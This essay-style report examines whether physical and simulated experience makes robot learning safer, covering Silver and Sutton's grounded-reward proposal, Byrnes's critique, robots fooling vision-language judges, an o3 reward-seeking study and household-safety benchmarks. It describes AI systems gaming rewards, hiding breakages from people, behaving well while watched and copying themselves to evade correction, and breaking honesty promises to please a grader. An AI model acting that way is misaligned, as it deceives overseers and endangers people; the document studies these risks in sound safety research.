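A simulator can also allow behaviour that its designers failed to forbid. The collection by Dharna and colleagues is a sequel to one that Lehman and colleagues first released in 2018. In the earlier collection, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back to move quickly without its feet touching the ground. When researchers later removed a rule that ended each attempt if a simulated humanoid fell, the humanoid dropped to the floor and slid along on its hips.

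Domain randomisation makes a simulator's mistakes harder to exploit, because a trick has to work across many versions of the simulator. It won't help if every version has the same mistake. Some tricks would be easy to spot on a real robot, since a humanoid that tried to surf on a box would go nowhere. Habits that usually work are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. A robot trained in a simulator where plates never chip might put real plates down hard to save time, and its owner might not notice until one broke in someone's hand.

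### What simulators leave out

Many simulators leave out the things that make household work dangerous. All of Hickok's simulated objects are rigid. Wang and colleagues' simulator has no soft tissue, so it can show whether the retractor moved but not what happened to the wound. Engineers can simulate cloth, liquids and flesh, but this is harder, and the robot may need data on properties that are difficult to measure, such as how much pressure an elderly person's skin can take.

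People are even harder to simulate. An engineer can program a simulated diner to reach for a glass, but would have to decide in advance when the diner reaches, hesitates or changes their mind. A robot trained for social common sense this way would mostly learn the engineer's assumptions about people. For example, if the simulated diner never came back for a half-eaten meal, the robot would learn to throw it away.

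Simulation helps only partly with rare injuries. Once engineers know about a danger, they can simulate it as often as they like, which they can't do in a real home. Figure could shove its simulated humanoids thousands of times, and a simulated toddler could run in front of the table-clearing robot at every dinner.

A simulator includes a danger only if the danger follows from its equations or training data, or its designers added it. If nobody in the simulation reaches into the dishwasher, practice there won't reveal the danger of a knife left pointing up. For hazards like this one, simulation lets a robot practise applying knowledge that people have given it.

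### Sutton's objection and the case for alternating

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks these gaps will never close. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains so many other agents. He calls any simulation of it "microscopic". His examples of this complexity include the friction and wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. He concludes that an agent must keep learning from real experience wherever it is.

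Sutton is probably right that no simulator will be complete, but for a narrow skill, a simulator has to model only the relevant part of the world accurately. Wang and colleagues' robot did well partly because the mask removed most of the room from its view, and Figure's humanoids can walk without modeling what people are thinking. Sutton's objection is stronger for a robot that works in a home, where it is hard to predict what will be relevant.

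The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded Oak Lab with him, replied that engineers must have found errors and fixed the simulator several times. He agreed that simulated practice is valuable, but thinks agents should build their own simulators and correct them from experience.

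Practice could then alternate between simulation and the real world. A robot might rehearse carrying glasses in simulation, carry a few plastic ones slowly in a real kitchen, record where they slipped, correct the simulator to match and practise again. Most of its mistakes would happen in simulation, where they do no harm. Argon's work with the pedal bin could be the start of such a cycle.

Correcting a simulator doesn't always improve the robot, though. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the original developers' model using data from a different physics simulator, which stood in for the real world. All 18 then made better short-term predictions, but 13 produced policies that failed, whereas the unadjusted model had produced policies that walked. A robot that corrects its own simulator therefore needs its resulting policy tested after each round, even if the simulator's predictions have improved.

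Alternating between simulation and real practice also can't stop a robot from encountering a danger for the first time in the real world if the simulator left it out. If the robot doesn't learn that glasses can shatter until a real one does, someone may already have been cut. Practising with sturdy objects and nobody nearby can limit the harm from that first mistake, but the robot then won't encounter dangers that arise only when people are around.

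## Do real consequences correct badly specified goals?

A robot that meets a danger for the first time in the real world can at least learn from the result. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this kind of learning could make AI safer. Sutton is the reinforcement learning pioneer who doubts that any simulator can be complete, and David Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Their argument bears on the claim that physical learning leaves an AI pursuing goals closer to what people meant.

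### Rewards that come from the world

Chatbots learn partly from human judgements made in advance. An expert might rate a cake recipe, for example, without anyone baking the cake. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which depend on what happens after the agent acts, such as whether people enjoyed the cake. Other possible signals include heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They want these rewards mainly to make agents more capable, because an agent that has to please an expert can't discover a method that the expert underrates.

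Silver and Sutton also give three reasons why such an agent might be safer. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when a part breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice when its behaviour upsets someone and change course. Second, people can correct its reward by trial and error. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton think signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. Third, physical experiments take time. Nobody can complete trials of a new drug overnight, even if an AI designed it, and such delays may slow an AI's efforts to improve itself.

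Silver and Sutton support these arguments with examples rather than experiments. They accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, because an agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that stops thinking in human ways may be harder to interpret. They also say that correcting the reward can't guarantee perfect alignment.

### Tuning a reward with user feedback

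The correction would work at two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward built from measured signals. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction determines how the reward combines those signals. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could do the combining, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

$$r_w = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the signals and $w_1$ to $w_n$ their weights. Let $\pi_w$ be the policy that the agent learns with weights $w$, and $U$ the user's satisfaction with it. The upper level then looks for the weights that achieve

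$$\max_w\ U(\pi_w)$$

A single complaint can correct a badly specified goal. Suppose a user asks for help getting fit, and the reward is 1 point per 1,000 steps plus 2 points per hour of sleep. The user currently walks 8,000 steps a day and sleeps 8 hours, which earns 24 points. The agent finds that adding late-night walks would earn 26 points, from 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, so it recommends them. The user complains of exhaustion, and the upper level doubles the weight on sleep. The old routine now earns 40 points and the routine with late walks earns 38, so the agent stops recommending the walks.

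Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, thinks the scheme would fail with a powerful agent. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers 100,000 steps a day, the agent earns 100 points regardless of how much weight the reward gives to sleep. Reducing the weight on steps to zero would remove the incentive, but the reward would no longer measure walking.

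A fitness app couldn't put a user's tracker in a shaker by itself, but a robot could. Most users would notice that their tracker was missing, though, and complain. The example shows how a measurement can improve without serving its purpose, but engineers could catch this particular trick with a fairly simple check. They could compare the steps with the user's heart rate, which wouldn't rise while the tracker was in the shaker.

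Byrnes's main objection to the two-level scheme is more general. He argues that if the upper level set weights on 100 signals, a powerful agent would do something dangerous under every possible setting. If so, a better method of choosing the weights wouldn't help. He hasn't proved that every setting is dangerous, but he invites readers to write down a reward and offers to explain how an agent could exploit it. He also acknowledges that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misunderstood it.

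Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the agent's overall objective could be the user's feedback, with the measured signals serving only as a means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then do well by pressuring or manipulating people into giving good feedback.

### Noticing distress and caring about it

On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system built to support human well-being would change its behaviour as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

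Byrnes argues that recognising distress is different from caring about it. In his example, someone sees Ahmed queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, hunters use their understanding of animals to kill them. Byrnes thinks people overlook this difference because most of us have an innate drive to fit in and to care about others, so learning what people want usually affects what we want too. An agent trained from scratch on measured signals would have no such drive unless its reward supplied one.

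He makes an exception for today's language models, which pick up human habits by learning to imitate human writing. If a language model seems kind, he takes that as some evidence that it is. A robot that gets its plans from such a model may therefore start with some consideration for people. But on his argument, the more of the robot's behaviour comes from trial and error, the less we can count on that consideration.

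Suppose the table-clearing robot hears a diner gasp as the plates smash, and its reward falls with each gasp. The robot can avoid gasps by no longer smashing plates, or by smashing them after everyone has left the room. Both require the same knowledge of people, and waiting may be easier to learn. If gasps don't affect the reward, the robot has no reason to change. Even the proposals for machines that care about others, such as the one with paired agents that had to keep themselves alive, relied on designers to build in that concern.

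The ability to adapt to broken hardware, which Silver and Sutton describe, also has a drawback. A policy that learns to work around a jammed joint might also learn to work around a safety filter, since both obstruct its goal. Continual learning gives an agent information about the effects of its actions that a fixed system would miss. But whether the agent uses that information to benefit people depends on its reward, which the information was supposed to correct.

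### Correcting an agent that can plan

Engineers already correct rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. But he thinks it will eventually fail, because a sufficiently capable agent will treat the engineers' intervention as another obstacle to plan for. Just as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed brings a packed lunch, an agent that expects engineers to change its goal might behave well while they watch, and copy itself to another computer in the meantime.

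Such an agent wouldn't need to seek reward for its own sake. It plans using a value function learned from past rewards, whose estimates may differ from the reward it would get from something new. Byrnes compares this to someone who refuses an addictive drug that would feel good because they don't want to become someone who craves it. For a similar reason, an agent might avoid being corrected. If it plans to copy itself or edit its own reward, a correction afterwards comes too late.

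A robot could also learn to evade correction without planning to. Clearing the table carefully earned −240 points, and sweeping everything off it earned −10, so sweeping gains 230 points. Suppose a person who notices broken plates labels the attempt a failure, which costs 500 points. If they notice with probability $q$, then sweeping changes the expected return by

$$230 - 500q$$

Sweeping loses points on average when $q$ is above 0.46. If the plates land in full view and $q$ is 0.9, it loses 220 points on average, so the robot learns to stop. But if they sometimes land behind the sofa, where $q$ is 0.1, those attempts gain 180 points on average, and training makes them more common. This happens even if the robot doesn't know that anyone is looking for broken plates. A larger penalty would discourage sweeping in both places, but it would also widen the difference in score between breakages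 that people see and those they don't.

A robot may learn that hiding things is a mistake while it is still bad at hiding them, but that lesson may not last as it gets better. A chess program, for example, first learns that losing its queen is bad, and later, when it plays better, that giving up its queen sometimes wins the game.

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said that such agents don't exist yet, and asked whether people who fear them are projecting their fears onto something unfamiliar. Byrnes replies that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also makes predictions about agents that don't exist yet, by reasoning about how their algorithms would work. His reply is fair, because if we can predict that such agents will make scientific discoveries, we can also try to predict their goals.

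Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it. He considers rewarding an agent only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, which would give it less reason to seize control. But this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. The argument for correction is stronger for today's robots than Byrnes's conclusion suggests, because they can't outwit the engineers who retrain them. Correction still depends on someone noticing the failure before it does serious harm.

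### Does the physical world slow AI down?

Physical experiments do limit how fast some kinds of research can go. Let $f$ be the fraction of a project's time that goes on physical trials that can't be shortened, and suppose AI does everything else $k$ times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

If a drug takes 10 years to develop and 4 of those years are trials, $f$ is 0.4. Even an infinitely fast AI could speed the project up by a factor of only 2.5. But if physical trials take 1% of the time, the limit is a factor of 100.

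Silver and Sutton apply the argument to AI self-improvement, where it is weaker because much of that work is writing and running programs. They also predict that agents running their own experiments could develop new drugs and materials at an unprecedented pace. Both predictions could be true, since research can be much faster than it is today and still have to wait for trials, but the delay is then less reassuring.

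Silver's own company may not be delayed much. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the startup wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Those systems learned from games that ran as fast as computers could play them. If the company's agents learn in a similar way, physical experiments won't slow that part of their training.

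Learning on real robots can be quick too. In *Robometer* (2026), a robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. The arm started from a policy already trained on a large collection of robot data and was learning one narrow skill, so this isn't evidence about how fast AI can improve itself. But it shows that a robot can learn a new behaviour, good or bad, before anyone has checked the last one. Fleets shorten the training time further by practising in parallel.

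The delay also affects safety work. If a robot's habit takes a year to injure someone, engineers who rely on real consequences may need a year to discover the danger. Changing the robot's policy takes less than an hour, so slow experiments give people time to catch mistakes only if the robot waits for the results before it changes again.

### Robots that fooled their judges

Two cases from 2017 show simulated robots satisfying a reward without doing the task. In one, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand on the judgements of people who compared short videos. They wanted the hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. They fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. In the other, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues wanted an arm to lift a toy brick onto another one, and rewarded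 it for the height of the brick's underside. The arm turned the brick upside down instead. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, neither robot exploited an error in the simulated physics, so both tricks could work in a real room.

Researchers now often use AI models instead of people to judge a robot's performance, because the models are cheaper. A vision-language model takes the instruction and camera images of the robot as input and scores the result. The reward is grounded in what actually happened, but only as far as the model can detect it from the images.

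*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 34 simulated tasks and 6 tasks with a real robot arm. The robots began with random movements and learned only from the judge's scores. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 of the 40 tasks with GPT-5 as judge, and on 5 with Gemini. Many of the other policies earned high scores but rarely completed the task. Robots learned to position the camera or the objects so that the judge reported success, much as Christiano's simulated hand had done.

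Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 simulated and real attempts by hand. Among the failures, the judge had seen a success that didn't happen in 42% of those with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 9% with SOLE-R1, the researchers' own judge. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were split among several judges. With SOLE-R1, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks, and most of its failures came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. SOLE-R1 became easier to fool when the researchers left genuine failed attempts out of its training. Newer general models may also be better judges than GPT-5, but a learning robot will tend to find the mistakes that remain.

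Judges make simple mistakes on real hardware as well. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. It gave the top score of 5 to a robot that had apparently not put down the toy monkey it was holding above a towel, and only 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open. If a robot learned from these scores, the first would encourage it to stop early and the second would discourage it from doing the job properly.

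*Robometer* comes closer to a controlled test of how much the judge matters. A real arm practised the same task with two judges, and succeeded in 55% of tests with the older one, RoboReward, and 85% with the new one, Robometer. Each rate comes from only 20 tests, so chance could explain some of the difference. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The arm could pick up the wrong object with either judge, but it learned to avoid doing so only with Robometer, where the mistake lowered its reward.

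### The wrong drawer

Robometer has a similar weakness on other tasks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's scores raised the rate of opening that drawer from about 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, from about 14% to 25%. A developer who checked only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

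The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with no further learning. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Reward during simulated training | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 13 | 10 |
| Robometer's score | 21 | 29 |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was done | 24 | 12 |
| Robometer's score, with other objects put back | 22 | 13 |

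Robometer did not rate the wrong drawer above the right one. Before training, its average score in simulation was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts achieved very little, so opening the wrong drawer was well above average. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for the best policy that also stays close to the starting one:

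$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is how likely the starting policy is to produce attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's reward, and a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to change more. If every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, failures other than wrong-drawer ones must score about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the share of successes by $e^{1.28} \approx 3.6$, wrong-drawer failures by $e^{1.22} \approx 3.4$ and other failures by $e^{0.36} \approx 1.4$. After rescaling to a total of 100%, attempts that achieved nothing become less common, while successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened in simulation.

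Developers can therefore test a judge before training. They run the starting policy, label the results and check whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues tried this check on nine simulated training studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. In one block-stacking setup, it predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%.

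The repair reset every object that the instruction didn't mention to its starting position in the final scene, then had Robometer score the new picture. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the drawer appeared not to have moved. The repair carried over to the real arm, but it relied on a simulator that tracks every object's position and can move objects back. So in this case the simulator helped correct a goal that camera images alone had left badly specified.

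### Learning what the grader wants

Unlike the drawer policies, a language model can represent the fact that it is being judged, and can learn to aim for the judge's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

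It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to do what its developers intend or to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, because both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

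| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. In a separate experiment on an open OpenAI model trained to cheat for reward, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

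These results support part of Byrnes's argument. Penalising dishonesty could teach a model to be honest, or only that this grader penalises it, and the model would behave the same way in training. In a comment below his essay, Byrnes expected ordinary correction to fix o3's lying and cheating fairly soon; his main warning was about much more capable agents. Højmark and colleagues are less confident in ordinary correction, and if they are right, a mild version of the problem has already begun.

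The experiments involved no robots. A VLA may have no concept of a grader, but the embodied reasoning model that plans for it could. Under the two-level scheme, the grader would be the user, whose satisfaction sets the weights. A model that had learned to please graders might tell the user that the kitchen is clean even if it isn't, because its training rewarded satisfying the user.

### What physical feedback exposes and what it rewards

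Physical feedback exposes a badly specified goal when the resulting behavior lowers the reward, or when someone notices the behavior and changes the reward. A robot rewarded for speed will stop building stacks of plates that topple back onto the table, because the toppling slows it down. If it throws away a half-eaten dinner, the diner will probably complain, and an engineer can then include complaints in the reward. The best part of Silver and Sutton's argument is that real-world feedback can, in such cases, reveal a gap in the goal that nobody anticipated.

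But when a failure passes for success, feedback rewards it, and more practice makes it worse. The upper drawer physically opened, and the real arm picked up the wrong object. A person in the room could have seen either mistake, but the judge scored both too highly and training made them more common. A robot that hides its breakages is rewarded in the same way, and so is one that clears away someone's dinner if the owner never finds out who took it.

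Other failures, such as leaving a knife point-up in the dishwasher basket, don't affect the reward until someone is hurt.

Engineers can expose more failures by measuring results in a way that the robot's training doesn't use. Luo and colleagues recommend this for wrong-object failures, which they could count because the simulator recorded which drawer had moved. In a home, someone could count the plates once a week. The count should stay out of the reward, or the robot could earn reward by fooling the count too, for instance by putting broken plates back in the cupboard with the cracks facing down.

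## Do robots run by language models notice danger and act on it?

To stop an upturned knife from hurting anyone, a robot has to recognise the danger beforehand. The models that plan for today's robots learned about knives mostly from text and images. That knowledge helps only if the robot can spot the knife in a camera image, work out that its own plan makes the knife dangerous, and change the plan in time.

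### How language models came to choose a robot's actions

In 2022 Google researchers gave a language model a list of skills that a robot already had, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. Their system, SayCan, scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{scene})$$

The language model used what it had learned from text to estimate how useful each action would be. Value functions trained by reinforcement learning used what the robot could see to estimate its chance of success. If someone says they have spilled their water, for example, the language model might give "pick up the mop" 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. But no mop is in view, so the chance of picking one up is only 0.05, compared with 0.8 for the sponge. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.24 for the sponge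 and 0.03 for the mop, so the robot picks up the sponge.

SayCan therefore used trial and error only to judge what the robot could do. A robot can put a knife in a dishwasher basket about as easily point up as point down, so the second probability would be nearly the same either way. Any caution about what the robot should do had to come from the language model, which couldn't see the room.

PaLM-E, from 2023, fed camera images as well as words into the language model, so it could plan from what was in front of the robot. RT-2, later that year, also produced the robot's movements. When asked, it picked a rock to use as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone who was tired. The robot recordings it was trained on hadn't covered such requests, so some common sense from the internet did carry over to controlling a robot. But a wrong choice in these examples would have been harmless,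 so they don't show whether knowledge of danger carries over too.

### Turning injury reports into a test

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. They used reports of ordinary accidents because they didn't want to wait for AI to injure people. The reports come from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments, which record around 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short description. One report describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

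An AI model rewrote the reports as short scenarios and added something a robot might do, such as telling the grandmother. Five people then answered questions about each scenario, and the researchers kept the 319 on which people agreed. The models being tested had to choose the most likely injury from four options and say how severe it would be. They also had to say whether the robot's action would remove, reduce, increase or not change the risk, and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards.

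The researchers also used a video generator to make 5-to-10-second clips in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and kept 287. Models had to find the last moment in each clip when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. In a third test, which used 164 images, models had to stay within a stated physical limit of the robot, such as how much it could lift.

Hospital reports are a good source for testing hazard knowledge because they describe accidents that nobody should let a robot learn from firsthand. But dropping the ambiguous scenarios probably made the test easier than recognizing hazards in a real kitchen, where people can also disagree about what is dangerous.

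| Task | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury, from text | 92.3% | Average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe, from text | 88.7% | Average of the same three |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% | Top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% | Top models |
| Find the last moment to step in, to within half a second | 56% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
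| Point to objects without breaking the robot's limits | 61.4% | Best model |

The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. Their 74% score for judging actions is well above the 38% a model would have scored by always answering that the action made no difference. But a robot that misjudges one action in four could easily choose one that doesn't help or makes matters worse.

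Models also recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. The gap was 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The videos and the text came from the same kind of hospital report, so the models probably knew enough about the injuries but had trouble seeing them develop.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to step in was 0.75 seconds away from the one people chose, nearly twice the time a glass takes to fall from a table. The real task is also harder than the test, because a robot has to act before it knows how the scene ends, while the models were asked about a recorded accident.

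A robot has to get all of this right at once. Suppose it recognises 92% of dangers, chooses a suitable response 74% of the time and finds the right moment 56% of the time. If these are independent, it handles only

$$0.92 \times 0.74 \times 0.56 \approx 0.38$$

or 38% of dangers properly. The scores came from different scenarios and sometimes different models, so this isn't an estimate for any real robot. But it shows how a model that nearly always names the right injury could still fail to prevent most of them.

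Noticing danger and acting on it is harder when a robot must respond quickly. Small models are fast and can run on the robot itself, but they generally did worse than large ones. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. A robot could use a small model to watch for danger and a large one to plan, but the small model would still have to notice the danger first.

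### Knowing the limits of a particular body

In the image test, the model received a rule about the robot and had to point to suitable objects. Under one rule, each arm could carry up to 10 kilograms, the robot needed both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and it couldn't lift anything heavier. The researchers counted a violation if any of the model's points fell on a forbidden object.

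Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. One robot had a simple clamp for a gripper and was not supposed to lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it swing round in its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip. Jindal and colleagues found that the shape and type of gripper caused the most errors, and suggest that models have had too little exposure to information about robot hardware. A description of a clamp may therefore not be enough for a model to work out what the clamp will drop. Similarly, the infants had to learn again which slopes they could manage when they began to walk.

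Other mistakes occurred even though the model had identified the danger. In one image, a climbing rope was glowing and smoking from friction. The robot's rule was not to touch anything hot from friction, and the model had to point to the items that met the rule. Google's embodied reasoning model wrote that the glowing section was hot and that it must avoid touching it. It then pointed to that section, because it had taken the request to mean finding the item that broke the rule. A robot reaching for that spot would have grabbed the hot rope.

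The researchers reduced such mistakes with little training. They gave the model 200 pairs of images and rules, with worked answers that listed every object, marked whether each one met the rule, and pointed only to those that did. Then they used reinforcement learning, penalizing the model for pointing to forbidden objects. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they compared it with, and its reasoning became half as long. Its pointing accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it hadn't just become reluctant to point.

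This was learning by trial and error, but nothing moved and nobody could get hurt. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real home. Letting models think for longer also reduced violations, especially in small models, although GPT models didn't improve consistently beyond a medium amount of thinking. A robot has time to think for longer before it picks up a hot pan, but not once the pan has begun to slip.

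### Google DeepMind's results in 2026

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the embodied reasoning model Google released in July 2026, stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. The model did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people.

Stopping a robot is better evidence that a model notices danger and acts on it than answering a question is, because the model must see the person and act on what it sees. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier by itself. A separate safety filter or a simple distance sensor would still be useful if the model missed someone.

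ER 2 is still weak at timing. On a test of finding the video frame where an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers almost a metre in that time. The test didn't involve people approaching a robot, so ER 2 may respond to them faster, but the size of the error is a good reason not to rely on it alone to avoid collisions.

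Google also introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada explains that it measures whether the embodied reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (commands for other software to carry out), can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These skills are closer to what a household robot needs than the ability to name injuries. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether someone has finished eating can ask instead of guessing.

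But a robot can make a good plan and still drop the plate. Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that Google released in November 2026, made robots' movements more reliable. Google evaluated it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

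Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, while a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials. If the robot handled 1,000 brackets a day at that rate, it would fail with 40 of them.

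The figure doesn't measure how dangerous those failures would be. A bracket put in the wrong container might delay the production line, while one that falls on someone's foot could injure them, but both count as failures. A robot could also brush past a worker before putting a bracket in the right place, and that would count as a success. Similarly, Gemini 4 Argon's lead on ERQA, the test of embodied reasoning, doesn't measure whether it would stop for a toddler.

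Google reports that Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to make it follow malicious instructions, and ER 2 resisted 82%. 凤凰网 reports both figures as results on Google's new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says Google didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on that test.

### What outside researchers found

Researchers outside Google have mostly tested older models, with less encouraging results. SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests AI agents on planning household tasks, some of them plainly dangerous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agent designs refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks.

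Today's models may well refuse more. An agent can also raise its refusal rate by refusing everything, so the rate means little unless the agent still does its ordinary work. But a 10% refusal rate is so low that these agents can't have been using much of the information about danger in their language models. Being asked to plan a task may have led them to treat the request as a problem to solve instead of something to question.

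Another benchmark, AgentSafe, scores perception, planning and execution separately, so it can locate an agent's mistake more precisely. Its 1,350 hazardous tasks are set in a simulated environment and involve risks to people, the surroundings and the robot itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that many agents perceived the hazard but failed to make a safe plan or carry one out. Better cameras or more facts about fire would probably have made little difference to those agents.

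Refusing is also the wrong response to most household dangers, because the request itself is usually harmless. If someone asks for soup and a tea towel is lying on the hob, the robot should move the towel and heat the soup. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) contrasts SafeAgentBench, which mainly tests whether agents abandon dangerous requests, with IS-Bench, where the instructions are neutral and risks appear as the scene changes. It argues that software that blocks unsafe actions struggles with tasks of the second kind because it stops the work without removing the danger. Its method gives the agent a memory of skills for handling hazards, so that it can remove the danger and continue the task. The benchmark *EmbodiSafety* (2026) also covers both understanding a risk and responding to it.

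In Butter-Bench (Sharrock et al., 2025), language models controlled a real robot vacuum cleaner on an errand to fetch butter for someone in an office, and didn't have to control any hands. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning routes with several steps and understanding the people they were serving. Models with extra training in embodied reasoning did no better, which counts against the idea that any training on robot problems will improve a robot's social behavior.

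The robot that photographed confidential material came from the same project. Its model may not have recognised the material as confidential, perhaps because it was hard to read in the picture, or it may have recognised it and treated the request as routine. We can't tell from the photograph which happened. The first mistake calls for better vision, and the second calls for training the model to refuse such requests while controlling a robot.

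### Right in words, unsafe in physics

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot's action can match what the user meant and still cause a collision or break something, because plans in words leave out forces, friction and timing. It describes robot arms that misunderstood instructions such as "move quickly" or "clear the area" and then used too much force or gripped objects in unstable places.

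Carrying a glass of water shows how much the words leave out. Suppose the embodied reasoning model writes "take the glass to the sink", which is the right decision. If the robot speeds up steadily with acceleration $a$, the water's surface tilts, and in a glass of radius $r$ the water rises at the back edge by

$$\Delta h = \frac{ra}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a radius of 3.5 centimetres and 1 centimetre of space below the rim, the water stays in the glass if the acceleration is below 2.8 metres per second squared. If the space is only 2 millimetres, the limit is 0.56. The same sentence therefore calls for movements five times as gentle in one case as in the other, and sloshing would lower both limits.

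This also illustrates Ma and colleagues' second point, that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. They conclude that checking a plan once before the robot starts isn't enough. Even if a developer has approved "take the glass to the sink" as a safe instruction, the robot would still have to check the water level in each glass.

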